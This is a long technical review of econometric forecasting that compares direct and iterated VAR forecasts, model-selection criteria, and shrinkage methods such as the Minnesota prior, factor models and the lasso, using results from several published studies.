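The researcher observes y and ε₁ and uses one lag to estimate the effect of ε₁ on y. A one-lag model omits the last term. When a = 0.9 and both shocks have variance 1, the large-sample formulas imply that the local projection has the lower mean squared error only if α is above about 6.8, even at its most favorable horizon (eight or nine periods).

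With 200 observations, α = 6.8 gives last period's ε₂ a leftover weight of 0.48. A standard significance test for a second lag of y would detect an error of that size about 87 per cent of the time. A researcher who ran the test would usually add the lag instead of abandoning the VAR.

### Choosing a method by its estimated error

A real forecaster doesn't know α. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, by González-Casasús and Schorfheide, chooses the method, lags and shrinkage by their estimated loss, as noted earlier. The criterion, called PC, works as follows:

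1. For each combination of method, lags and shrinkage, estimate the coefficients that link today's data to the value h periods ahead. For an iterated forecast, this means estimating the one-step model and applying it h times.
2. Use those coefficients to predict the data in the sample h periods ahead. Calculate the average squared error and multiply it by the number of observations, T.
3. Add a penalty of twice the estimated covariance between the candidate's coefficient errors and those of a direct regression without shrinkage, scaled by the typical size of the data.
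4. Choose the combination with the lowest total.

Without the penalty, the unshrunk direct regression would always score best for a given number of lags, because it minimizes the error calculated in step 2, partly by fitting noise. Candidates whose coefficient errors more closely resemble those of the direct regression have also fitted more noise, so they receive a larger penalty.

For a single series with one lag and no shrinkage, the penalty is twice the estimation error calculated earlier. With a = 0.9 and a horizon of ten periods, it is 30.0 times the shock variance for the iterated forecast and 62.4 times for the direct one. The direct forecast is therefore chosen only if it lowers the in-sample sum of squared errors by more than 32.4 times the shock variance, or about 7 per cent with 100 observations.

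PC estimates the differences in expected error correctly on average in large samples, but its estimates remain noisy however long the sample is. Misspecification is assumed to be only about as large as the sampling noise, so no method can measure it precisely.

González-Casasús and Schorfheide tested PC on six simulated series with 500 observations, at horizons of two, four and six periods. They based the process on a one-lag VAR fitted to American data. In the misspecified version, they added effects of the previous ten periods' shocks, with random weights multiplied by α/√T, where α was 2.

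When the one-lag VAR was correct, PC chose the iterated forecast in 71 per cent of samples at two periods and 87 per cent at six. When the VAR was misspecified, it chose the direct forecast in at least 93 per cent of samples at every horizon. These were usually the right choices. Four periods ahead, with α = 2 and shrinkage chosen by PC, the two methods performed as follows:

| Lags | Direct | Iterated |
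|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 51 |
| 2 | 25 | 43 |
| 4 | −40 | 10 |
| 6 | −58 | −33 |

Lower values are better, and zero marks the expected loss of an unshrunk direct forecast with six lags. Direct forecasts do better than iterated ones in every row, but the number of lags matters more than the method. An iterated forecast with six lags does better than a direct forecast with one or two.

PC selected six lags, the maximum allowed, in every misspecified sample, but the added effects lasted ten periods. The simulation therefore can't show whether an iterated VAR with more lags would have closed the gap in accuracy.

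The misspecification was also severe. If the six shocks have equal variances, the added effects have about 48 per cent as much variance as the shocks, compared with about 1 per cent in the earlier example of a slightly wrong VAR. Five hundred observations are 125 years of quarterly data, a length that favors direct regressions.

The main alternative to PC was the marginal data density, which Bayesian forecasters commonly use to choose shrinkage and lags. It measures how probable the observed data were under the model and prior, but can't be used to choose between direct and iterated forecasts. The two criteria led to similar accuracy when the VAR was correct. When it was misspecified, PC did much better in most settings, partly because the marginal data density always selected one lag. An exception was the forecast four periods ahead, where PC's choice of shrinkage made the direct forecast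 with two lags worse.

An August 2026 revision of the paper repeats the exercise with processes based on medium and large VARs. Choosing by PC again reduced forecast accuracy only slightly when the model was right and improved it substantially when the model was wrong. The revision also reports that choosing the shrinkage and lags well often narrows the gap between direct and iterated forecasts.

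### Where the ranking changes

When the fitted VAR contained the true process and the prior did not distort it, iterated forecasts were, on average, more accurate than direct forecasts or about equally accurate. This held for samples of about 80 to 500 observations and horizons of 2 to 12 periods. It also held for the two-factor process of Pesaran and colleagues, which extended the range to samples of 60 observations and horizons of 24 periods.

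When the model is wrong, the sample size at which direct forecasts become more accurate depends on the horizon. In the highly predictable chain process, it was below 60 observations at three periods, around 240 at six, and more than 240 at 12 and 24. With the severe misspecification in the PC simulations, direct forecasts were more accurate at two, four and six periods with 500 observations, the only sample size at which that study compared the methods' accuracy.

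The studies' results agree that the model must be badly wrong for the ranking to change. In the chain process, the factors missing from the iterated model accounted for 20 per cent of the target's variance at three periods. The PC simulations tested only a correct model (α = 0) and a severely misspecified one (α = 2), so they don't show how much misspecification it takes to change the ranking.

In the chain process, as in the earlier example of a missing lag, direct forecasts were more accurate at short horizons and iterated forecasts were more accurate at long ones. None of these simulations clearly shows the opposite pattern.

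How misspecified VARs are for real economies is a separate question. González-Casasús and Schorfheide applied PC to 200 random sets of six American series from 1984 to 2006. At a horizon of six quarters, it selected the direct forecast in more than 90 per cent of the sets, except when the model had six lags. But they had first filtered the data with a procedure that normally removes what was predictable two years earlier. Applied to a random walk, this filter leaves roughly the sum of the last eight quarterly shocks. Iterating a one-lag model of that sum six quarters ahead puts a weight of 0.45 on the current value, when the right weight is 0.25. The filter may therefore have created some of the misspecification that led PC to select direct forecasts.

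## Tests on past data: VARs against single-target equations

Simulations can show how wrong a VAR must be before direct forecasts become more accurate, but not how wrong VARs are for real economies. To study that, researchers make both kinds of forecast from the same historical data and compare the errors. Marcellino and colleagues did this with 170 monthly series on the American economy from 1959 to 2002, while the largest earlier study they knew of covered nine.

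### Two thousand random pairs

The 170 series fall into five categories: output and sales; employment; construction, inventories and orders; interest rates and asset prices; and prices, wages and money. Marcellino and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs of series at random, 200 from each of the ten combinations of two categories. They forecast both series in every pair 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, which gave 4,000 comparisons at each horizon.

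For each pair, the iterated forecast came from a two-series VAR. The direct forecast came from a single-target equation with one indicator, which regressed the target's total change over the next h months on past values of both series. Both methods used ordinary least squares without shrinkage.

The study used four rules for the number of lags: always four, always twelve, or the number from zero to twelve selected by AIC or by BIC. Both criteria were based on the VAR's fit one month ahead but the direct equation's fit h months ahead, so they could select different numbers of lags for the two methods.

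In a working paper of February 2004, Marcellino and colleagues counted 171 series because the appendix listed a stock index of financial companies twice. The published article lists it once, and the results for pairs are the same in both versions. The average relative MSFEs, direct to iterated, were:

| Lag rule | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
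| 12 lags | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| AIC | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.06 |

Under every rule, the direct equations had become less accurate relative to the iterated forecasts by 24 months. If feeding forecasts back in were the main problem at long horizons, their relative accuracy should have improved as the horizon lengthened. The formulas for estimation noise predict this decline when the one-step model is roughly right, and Marcellino and colleagues concluded that their one-month models were not badly misspecified.

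The results varied widely around the averages. With AIC lags at 24 months, the direct equation was more accurate than the VAR in about a quarter of the comparisons. Its MSFE was at least 13 per cent lower than the VAR's in a tenth of them, and at least 47 per cent higher in another tenth. An average of ratios gives extra weight to large values, but the median ratio was also well above 1, at 1.11.

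The results with BIC lags seem to favor the direct equations up to a year ahead, but mainly because BIC was a poor way to choose the VAR's lags. At twelve months, compared with a four-lag VAR, the average MSFE was 6 per cent higher for the VAR with BIC lags, 3 per cent higher for the direct equation with BIC lags, and 1 per cent lower for the VAR with AIC lags. A forecaster who wanted the best average result would therefore have iterated the VAR with AIC lags.

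### More than estimation noise?

Marcellino and colleagues tested statistical significance only for forecasts of a series from its own past. They fitted an autoregression to each of the 170 series and used these models to simulate 200 data sets. The simulated shocks were correlated across series, as real ones are, and their size could change after 1982, when the American economy became less volatile. The researchers then repeated the forecasting test on each data set to see what relative MSFEs to expect when the iterated model is correctly specified.

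With four lags, the average relative MSFE at three months was 0.99 in the real data, lower than in any of the simulations. Short autoregressions were therefore detectably wrong, though a gain of 1 per cent has little practical value.

The results for AIC lags are more puzzling, because the average relative MSFE at 24 months was 1.09, higher than in all 200 simulations. Direct forecasts thus did worse against the real iterated forecasts than they would have against a perfect model. Marcellino and colleagues attribute the direct method's losses to estimation noise, but their simulations already include that noise, so something else must have added to the losses. Changes in the economy over time may have contributed, since the simulations kept every series' coefficients fixed for more than 40 years, but they did not test this.

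### Prices, wages and money

VARs with few lags forecast one category badly. For prices, wages and money, the average MSFEs relative to a four-lag iterated VAR were:

| Lag rule | Iterated, 12 months | Direct, 12 months | Iterated, 24 months | Direct, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lags | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 12 lags | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| AIC | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
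| BIC | 1.15 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 0.97 |

With four lags, the direct equation's MSFE was 13 per cent lower than the VAR's at twelve months. But giving the VAR twelve lags lowered its MSFE by 21 per cent, which made it slightly more accurate than any of the direct equations, and its lead was larger at 24 months. For the other categories, going from four lags to twelve raised the VAR's MSFE by 5 to 8 per cent at twelve months.

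The direct method appears to help with prices and wages because these series depend weakly on a long stretch of their own past. Marcellino and colleagues examined the eight price and wage series for which the method had helped most. They fitted models with a moving-average term, which lets the previous month's shock enter this month's value directly. Written as ordinary autoregressions, these models have infinitely many lags, with slowly shrinking weights. For construction wages, each weight after the second lag is 93 per cent of the one before, so the weights take between nine and ten months to halve, and a four-lag model leaves most of them out.

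A slow-moving trend in inflation combined with one-month noise would produce this pattern. The situation is the same as in the earlier example of noisy measurements, where iterating a short model discounted the latest figure too heavily.

AIC chose too few lags for the VARs for these series. A likely reason is that a VAR uses the same number of lags in every equation, and every price series in the study was paired with a series from another category, which usually needed fewer lags. In forecasts of prices, wages and money from their own past alone, AIC came closer to the twelve-lag result. At twelve months, the MSFE with AIC was 0.83 times that of a four-lag autoregression, compared with 0.80 with twelve lags. A single-target equation has an advantage here because its lags need to suit only one series.

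### The same comparison after 2002

McCracken and McGillicuddy (2019) repeated the exercise with newer data, again drawing 2,000 random pairs, this time from 121 series in FRED-MD, a public database of monthly American statistics. For the period that Marcellino and colleagues had studied, the average relative MSFEs with AIC lags were 1.01, 1.03, 1.06 and 1.13 at the four horizons, almost the same as the original 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15. The earlier result therefore did not depend on the exact list of series or the revision of the data.

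They then forecast the years 2003 to 2016, first with models fitted to data from 1959 onwards and then with models fitted only to data from 1984 onwards. Economists call the calmer period that began around 1984 the Great Moderation. With AIC lags, the average relative MSFEs for ordinary forecasts, which assume nothing about the future of the other series, were:

| Series forecast | Months ahead | 1979–2002, data from 1959 | 2003–16, data from 1959 | 2003–16, data from 1984 |
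|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| All | 12 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| All | 24 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| Prices, wages and money | 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Prices, wages and money | 12 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Prices, wages and money | 24 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Pairs without prices, wages or money | 3 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Pairs without prices, wages or money | 12 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
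| Pairs without prices, wages or money | 24 | 1.18 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

The earlier pattern reverses in the last column. The VARs were about as accurate as the direct equations at three months but fell further behind as the horizon lengthened, which is consistent with the common claim about compounding errors. Most of the reversal comes from prices, wages and money, where the direct equations' MSFE was 36 per cent lower at 24 months. For pairs without such series, the VARs' earlier advantage at 24 months became a disadvantage of about 4 per cent.

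McCracken and McGillicuddy were mainly interested in conditional forecasts, for which they gave each method the actual future path of the other series. In these forecasts, the direct equations were no more accurate overall. With data from 1984 and AIC lags, the average relative MSFE was between 1.00 and 1.02 at every horizon they reported. But for prices, wages and money, it was 0.97 at three months, 0.79 at twelve and 0.76 at 24.

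### Three-variable systems

McCracken and McGillicuddy also built 150 systems more like those used in practice, since central banks rarely forecast from random pairs of series. Each system had one real series (such as industrial production), one nominal series (such as consumer prices) and one financial series.

With data from 1984 and AIC lags, the direct equations' conditional forecasts of the nominal series had an average relative MSFE of 0.90 at 3 months, 0.57 at 12 months and 0.43 at 24 months. With BIC lags, the 24-month figure fell to 0.33. The ordinary forecasts gave nearly the same figures with AIC lags (0.90, 0.56 and 0.41), so the gains did not depend on knowing future values. Direct and iterated forecasts of the real series were about equally accurate, with relative MSFEs between 1.01 and 1.03.

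Part of the gap in the nominal series comes from the lag rules. For conditional forecasts 24 months ahead, the average MSFEs relative to a four-lag iterated VAR were:

| Lag rule | Iterated, 1979–2002 | Direct, 1979–2002 | Iterated, 2003–16 | Direct, 2003–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 12 lags | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| AIC | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| BIC | 1.42 | 0.89 | 1.38 | 0.45 |

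The figures for 2003–16 use data from 1984 onward. A VAR with twelve lags was much better than one with lags chosen by AIC, so AIC again chose too few. In the earlier period, twelve lags were enough to put the VAR ahead of the direct equation, but in 2003–16 the direct equation with twelve lags had an MSFE about 40 per cent lower than the VAR's.

These gains are less certain than they look. The 150 systems contain only five nominal series: manufacturing wages, the oil price, producer prices and two measures of consumer prices. Each appears in 30 systems, so the 150 results are far from independent. The period is also short. Outcomes for the 24-month forecasts run from December 2004 to December 2016, which is only about six non-overlapping two-year periods, and the financial crisis dominates one or two of them.

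McCracken and McGillicuddy ran a simple significance test on each comparison. For the ordinary 24-month forecasts of nominal series with AIC lags, where the direct equation's average MSFE was 59 per cent lower than the VAR's, the direct equation was significantly better in 26 per cent of the systems and the VAR in none.

### Why did the direct equations improve?

Marcellino and colleagues had noticed a hint of this change. When they split their test period in half, the direct forecasts did slightly better, relative to the iterated ones, in the later half. They took this as a sign that longer samples had reduced the direct method's estimation noise.

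The later results count against that explanation. A model fitted to data starting in 1984 had about 19 years of observations when it made its first forecast for 2003, compared with 44 for a model fitted to data starting in 1959. The shorter sample should have hurt the direct equations more, but they gained most with it.

McCracken and McGillicuddy tried two other explanations, but neither was conclusive. They began with misspecification, which in theory favors direct forecasts. For each three-variable VAR, they tested whether the forecast errors averaged zero, whether they were unrelated to the forecasts, and whether knowing another series' future path reduced them by as much as the VAR implied. To their surprise, the VARs usually failed less often in the newer period. With twelve lags at 24 months, for example, the share failing the last test, which concerns conditional forecasts, fell from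 52 to 18 per cent.

But the newer test period was 14 years long and the older one 24, and a test with fewer forecasts is less able to detect a faulty model. There is also an exception to the overall figures among the nominal series, which matter most. When VARs of these series had two lags, the number BIC often chose, the share of systems whose three-month errors were related to the forecasts rose from 9 to 97 per cent. At 24 months the share rose from 5 to 28 per cent, though at twelve months it fell from 25 to 19 per cent. Misspecification therefore remains a plausible reason for the VARs' poor forecasts of prices.

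Their other idea was that the economy had become harder to predict after 1984 and that this affected simpler equations less. They calculated BIC for 1959–83 and 1984–2008 and compared the percentage improvement for each direct equation with that for the matching VAR. The direct equation improved more, or deteriorated less, in 86 per cent of cases for real series at twelve months and in about 70 per cent for nominal series at 24 months. For financial series the split was roughly even.

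This evidence is weak, partly because a percentage change in BIC depends on the units of the data. Measuring growth in percentage points instead of fractions adds a constant to the BIC, which changes the percentage without changing the fit. The results also favored the direct equations most clearly for real series, although the largest gains in accuracy were for nominal ones.

It is also unclear whether the direct equations were simpler in the way that matters. For an ordinary forecast with the same lags, a direct equation has as many coefficients as one equation of the VAR. For a conditional forecast it has more, because each month of the assumed path adds one. With three series, twelve lags and a 24-month path, it has 61 coefficients. In simulations by Pesaran and colleagues, the iterated forecast also did relatively better when the target was less predictable.

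### Differencing prices twice

Another possible explanation is how McCracken and McGillicuddy prepared the data. They differenced most of the nominal series twice, so their models forecast changes in inflation. Marcellino and colleagues differenced these series once in their main results. Differencing twice works well when inflation drifts without returning to any particular level, as it seemed to do in the 1970s, but poorly when inflation is stable.

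An extreme case shows how this can hurt a VAR. Suppose monthly inflation is a constant plus independent noise, and the forecaster models the change in inflation with one lag. On average, half of any change reverses the next month, so the coefficient is −0.5. Iterating this model gives a long-run forecast equal to two thirds of the latest month's inflation plus one third of the previous month's. A direct regression weights the two months equally, which averages out more of the noise.

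For the price level, the errors in monthly inflation add up:

| Months ahead | Iterated MSFE | Direct MSFE | Relative MSFE | MSFE from forecasting average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 0.96 | 3 |
| 12 | 91 | 84 | 0.92 | 12 |
| 24 | 342 | 312 | 0.91 | 24 |

The direct method's advantage grows with the horizon, as it did in the real data after 2002. It would be much larger if the direct equation used more lags. With twelve lags, its MSFE at 24 months would be 68, a fifth of the one-lag iterated model's. But both methods do far worse than predicting the long-run average of inflation, so the main mistake is the second differencing.

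This example is too simple to account for the size of the gains, and McCracken and McGillicuddy do not report results with nominal series differenced once. Double differencing also did not hurt the iterated method in the earlier period. When Marcellino and colleagues tried it on prices, wages and money, direct and iterated autoregressions with twelve lags had the same average MSFE at 24 months. Under this explanation, double differencing would become a problem only once inflation had settled down. It also cannot explain why VARs lost their advantage for output, employment and interest rates, which were not differenced twice.

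### How far the results reach

Both studies compare direct forecasts with iterated ones, and the example of stable inflation shows why that is not enough to judge a VAR. Even where the relative MSFE was 1.15, both methods might have been less accurate than a forecast of average growth. The published comparisons also don't show whether including the second series in a pair improved the forecasts. Marcellino and colleagues report the accuracy of single-series models relative to a four-lag autoregression and of pairs relative to a four-lag VAR, but they give no figures linking the two sets of results.

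Because the pairs were chosen at random, the results are about American monthly series in general. They are less informative for a forecaster who has picked an indicator for a good reason, such as new orders to predict production. The sampling also excluded pairs from the same category, such as two interest rates or two price indices, which might be cointegrated. A VAR in differences is misspecified for cointegrated series, so the comparison might come out differently for those pairs.

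All the main results use revised data, but this may matter little for the choice of method. McCracken and McGillicuddy repeated their three-variable tests with the figures available at each date and report little difference, though they do not show the results.

The conditional tests are also limited because they supply the true future path of another series. McCracken and McGillicuddy gave both methods the same true path to test the methods rather than the scenarios. But a bank preparing for a recession that may never happen assumes a path, often one more extreme than anything in the estimation data. An equation that does well with paths that occurred may do badly with such a scenario.

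Both studies also cover only the United States and estimate every VAR by least squares. A Bayesian or factor-augmented VAR might have avoided some of the losses.

### The pandemic and the inflation that followed

McCracken and McGillicuddy's data end in 2016, before the collapse in output in 2020 and the surge in inflation in 2021–22. The surge would be the more interesting test, because their strongest results concern prices in a period when inflation was mostly low and stable. In the example of double differencing, the iterated forecast gave more weight to the latest month. That made it less accurate when inflation was stable, but could have made it more accurate when inflation rose for many months in a row.

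Later work does not fill this gap. Sugita supplemented his simulations of Bayesian VARs with an illustration on American data, but this is much narrower than a test on thousands of pairs. *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data* (Łapiński and Ziółkowski, 2025) reports that a "direct" method improved accuracy by 33 per cent on average. It argues that small errors accumulate when a model uses its own forecasts as inputs.

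However, they use "direct" for a method that retrains a model on data extended with its own earlier forecasts, whereas a direct regression in the usual sense uses only actual observations. The models they combine range from average growth rates to a neural network and do not include a VAR. Retraining a VAR fitted by least squares in this way would not change its coefficients or forecasts, because the added forecasts lie exactly on the fitted equations.

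Researchers who test other forecasting methods on recent data often leave out the worst months of the pandemic. *MACROCAST* (2026) evaluates forecasts from August 1999 to December 2024, using only the data available at each date, but excludes forecasts for January to June 2020. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) covers 2020 to 2022 but leaves out March to June 2020. Even so, its econometric models sometimes made large errors in the second half of 2020.

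Months left out of the evaluation remain in the data used to fit the models. Mnasri, Dionne and colleagues (2025) state in *COVID-19, US macroeconomic tail risk, and inflation forecasts* that the extreme observations substantially distort both the coefficients and the forecasts of standard Bayesian VARs. These observations could also distort direct equations. When a regression predicts the total change over 24 months, a single extreme month is part of 24 overlapping outcomes, while in a one-month VAR it is the outcome only once.

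Marcellino and colleagues dropped values very far from a series' median, a rule that would probably have removed the worst months of 2020 from many series. If researchers reran the test on data through 2026, the results would therefore depend partly on how they treated a few observations. The 2021–22 rise in prices was less abrupt and would give a fairer test of whether direct equations still forecast inflation better than VARs.

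## Tests of VARs with fewer or restrained coefficients

The VARs in those tests had only two or three series, and least squares estimated them well enough. It is unreliable with dozens of series, because each added series adds coefficients to every equation. One remedy keeps all the coefficients but pulls them towards simple values. Others set many coefficients to zero or condense the series into a few averages before fitting the model.

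### The Minnesota prior

*Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Litterman, 1986) argues for restraining coefficients instead of following the usual practice of dropping variables. Leaving a series out of an equation treats its coefficient as certainly zero, while including it by least squares assumes that nothing is known about the coefficient. Litterman thought economists' knowledge usually fell somewhere in between. Cutting off the lags after the fourth has the same fault, because nobody believes that the fourth lag's coefficient could take any value while the fifth's must be zero. The software company Estima calls Litterman's alternative "fuzzy" restrictions, as opposed to hard ones.

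The best-known set of such restrictions is the Minnesota prior, named after the state where Litterman worked, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Its expected weights, as in Sugita's simulations, are those of a random walk. In the usual form, the standard deviations around these expected weights in the equation for series i are:

own value l periods ago: λ/l

value of series j, l periods ago: θ·(λ/l)·(sᵢ/sⱼ)

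The number λ sets the overall strength of the prior, and a smaller λ pulls harder. Dividing by l pulls distant lags closer to zero. A θ below 1 does the same to the other series, and the ratio of shock sizes, sᵢ/sⱼ, adjusts for differences in units. With λ = 0.2, θ = 0.5 and equal shock sizes, the prior is:

| Lag | Own past: expected weight | Standard deviation | Other series: expected weight | Standard deviation |
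|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.008 |

For one coefficient taken alone, the final estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the least-squares estimate. The weight on the least-squares estimate is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the squared standard error. Suppose least squares gives 0.80 for a series' own first lag, with a standard error of 0.10. The weight is then 0.8, and the final estimate is 0.84. If least squares gives 0.20 for another series' fourth lag, with the same standard error, the weight is about 0.06 and the final estimate is about 0.01. With more observations, the standard errors shrink and the prior matters less.

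Litterman tested the idea in a simulation with six possible predictors. In each of 3,000 trials he drew the true coefficients at random, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first predictor, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The score is the total squared error of the six estimated coefficients, which here equals the amount that estimation adds to the MSFE. When the predictors together explained 27 per cent of the target's variance, the scores were:

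| Method | 13 observations | 31 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, first predictor only | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Least squares, first two predictors | 1.09 | 0.56 |
| Least squares, all six | 4.23 | 1.02 |
| Predictors chosen by significance tests | 1.87 | 0.69 |
| All six, with the correct prior | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| All six, with a prior variance four times too large | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Setting every coefficient to zero would score 1.49 on average, far better than estimating all six by least squares with 13 observations. Least squares and the correct prior tied when there were 31 observations and the predictors explained 97 per cent of the variance.

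Litterman acknowledged that the simulation favors the prior, because he drew the coefficients from the distribution that the prior assumed. His wrong prior was also only mildly wrong, since it was too loose but still centered on the right values. Sugita's simulations with the Minnesota prior suggested that a badly centered prior can do real damage.

The center matters especially for iterated forecasts, because a weight of 1 carries today's value forward indefinitely, while a weight of 0 moves the forecast straight to the mean. Forecasters therefore usually replace the 1 with 0 after differencing the data.

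### Five years of live forecasts

Litterman had also spent five years forecasting the American economy with a small Bayesian VAR. On average, its forecasts were as accurate as those of the best-known commercial forecasting services. Unlike the commercial forecasters, Litterman did not adjust his model's output by judgment, so others could reproduce his forecasts at little cost.

A live record is stronger evidence than a pseudo-out-of-sample test in one respect, because the forecaster cannot adjust the model after seeing the outcomes. But Litterman's five-year record covers only 20 quarters, or five non-overlapping one-year periods. He argued that economic data are scarcer than they look because the number of business cycles observed is what matters for forecasting output or prices. His own record was very short by that standard.

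The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the prior, because the commercial models differed from Litterman's in their equations, data and use of judgment. His record shows that a restrained VAR could compete with expensive alternatives, but not how much worse an unrestrained one would have done.

### More than a hundred series

Nicholson, Matteson and Bien (2017), in *VARX-L*, recount that Litterman's early models were small, and that when he built one with 40 variables, he also limited how many could enter each equation. Later work dropped those extra limits. Banbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Large Bayesian VARs*, found that adding series to a small VAR can improve its forecasts if the forecaster also strengthens the shrinkage.

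The prior needs to be stronger when there are more series because their effects add up. If the series are standardized to have variance 1, and the prior standard deviation of each other series' weight is 0.1, then the combined effect of four other series on the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √4 = 0.2. With 130 other series, it is 0.1 × √130 = 1.14, so under the prior they would typically move the forecast by more than the target normally varies. Keeping the combined effect at 0.2 requires a standard deviation of about 0.018 for each weight.

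Banbura and colleagues' largest VAR, with 131 American series, clearly forecast better than versions with three and seven. A version with 20 did about as well as the largest, so most of the benefit came from the first dozen or so added series. Iterating the large VAR requires predicting all 131 series at every step, so the result also suggests that forecasting extra series doesn't necessarily make the target's forecast worse.

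### Replacing the series with a few factors

Many economic series rise and fall together, so a few averages can hold much of their information. Principal components analysis finds these averages. It standardizes the series and then looks for the weighted sum

f(t) = w₁·x₁(t) + w₂·x₂(t) + … + wₙ·xₙ(t)

with the largest variance, subject to the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and forecasters use it as an estimate of a common factor.

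The factor-augmented VAR of Pesaran and colleagues is a one-way version, in which the factors help predict the target but not the reverse:

y(t+1) = c + a·y(t) + b·f(t) + shock to y

f(t+1) = d + D·f(t) + shocks to the factors

The model leaves out any effect of y on the factors, which should matter little when y is only one of many series the factors are estimated from. The same factor forecasts can then be used to forecast every target.

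Besides their simulations, Pesaran and colleagues tested this model on the 170 American series that Marcellino and colleagues had collected. They took one factor from each of the five categories of series. They estimated the models on the latest ten or 20 years of data and made forecasts for 1979 to 2002. The table gives average MSFEs with AIC choosing the models, relative to an iterated autoregression fitted to ten years of the target's own past:

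| Model | Years of data | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past, iterated | 20 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Factors, iterated | 10 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Factors, direct | 10 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Factors, iterated | 20 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Factors, direct | 20 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.13 |

With 20 years of data, the iterated factor model was more accurate than the iterated autoregression for 66 per cent of the series at three months and 60 per cent at 24 months. On these averages the factors seem to be of little use beyond three months because the factor models forecast the 35 series on prices, wages and money very badly. For the other 135 series, the iterated factor models had a lower average MSFE than the autoregression at almost every horizon and with both lengths of data. But few individual results were decisive,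 and the iterated factor models were significantly better than the ten-year autoregression about as often as they were significantly worse.

### Why factors failed for prices and wages

The failure for prices, wages and money was mostly a matter of bias, meaning that the errors did not average out to zero. With 20 years of data, the squared average error for these series, as a percentage of the MSFE of the ten-year autoregression, was:

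| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past, iterated, AIC | 4 | 9 | 18 | 37 |
| Own past, iterated, BIC | 14 | 32 | 61 | 104 |
| Factors, iterated, AIC | 15 | 35 | 68 | 124 |
| Factors, direct, AIC | 9 | 13 | 17 | 25 |

The second row suggests that the factors did not cause the bias, because autoregressions chosen by BIC contain no factors but had nearly as much. Both kinds of model probably had too few lags. Pesaran and colleagues allowed no more than two lags in the factor models. They allowed up to twelve in the autoregressions, but BIC tends to select few. Marcellino and colleagues found that a VAR needs many lags for prices and wages in particular.

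A model with too few lags tends to underestimate how long inflation stays away from its average. After the 1970s, that average was high, so forecasts that returned to it quickly would have been too high while inflation was falling. The bias at twelve months was also twice as large with 20 years of data as with ten, which fits with old, high inflation figures pulling the forecasts up.

Here a wrong one-month model did more harm the further the forecaster iterated it, even relative to the errors of a reasonable alternative, and the direct equations avoided most of that harm. But iteration did not generally have this effect. For the other 135 series at 24 months, the iterated factor model's squared average error was 14 per cent of the benchmark MSFE, and the direct model's was 22 per cent.

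### The lasso and VARX models

The lasso chooses coefficients to minimize the sum of squared residuals plus a penalty equal to a number λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If the predictors are uncorrelated, this moves every least-squares estimate towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.1, an estimate of 0.50 becomes 0.40, and one of 0.08 becomes 0. The Minnesota prior also shrinks small coefficients but almost never sets them to zero.

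Nicholson and colleagues also used grouped versions of the lasso, which keep or remove whole blocks of coefficients. One version separates, at each lag, the coefficients on each series' own past from those on the other series, so that the penalty can shrink the two groups by different amounts depending on the data.

They applied these penalties to a VARX, a VAR with additional outside series that it uses but does not forecast. With one lag of each:

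Y(t+1) = c + A·Y(t) + B·X(t) + shocks

Iterating this model, like iterating a single-target equation, requires future values of X, so Nicholson and colleagues fitted a direct regression for each horizon. They justified this by citing Marcellino and colleagues on the robustness of direct forecasts to misspecification, although iterated forecasts were usually more accurate in that study's tests.

With 20 series to forecast, 20 outside series and four lags of each, every equation in a VARX has 161 coefficients, as many as in a VAR of all 40 series. The VARX only omits the 20 equations for the outside series, so it needs a penalty just as much.

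Nicholson and colleagues ran three tests on quarterly data. They forecast 20 American series with the help of 20 others, 40 American series with the help of 128 others, and four Canadian series with the help of 20 American ones. They used the middle third of the data to choose the penalties and roughly the last 15 years, up to 2007, to measure accuracy. The MSFEs, relative to always predicting the historical mean, were:

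| Method | 20 series, 1 quarter | 20 series, 4 quarters | 40 series, 1 quarter | 40 series, 4 quarters | Canada, 1 quarter | Canada, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lasso | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Lasso, own and other lags grouped | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Factor model | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
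| Least squares, lags chosen by BIC | 0.95 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
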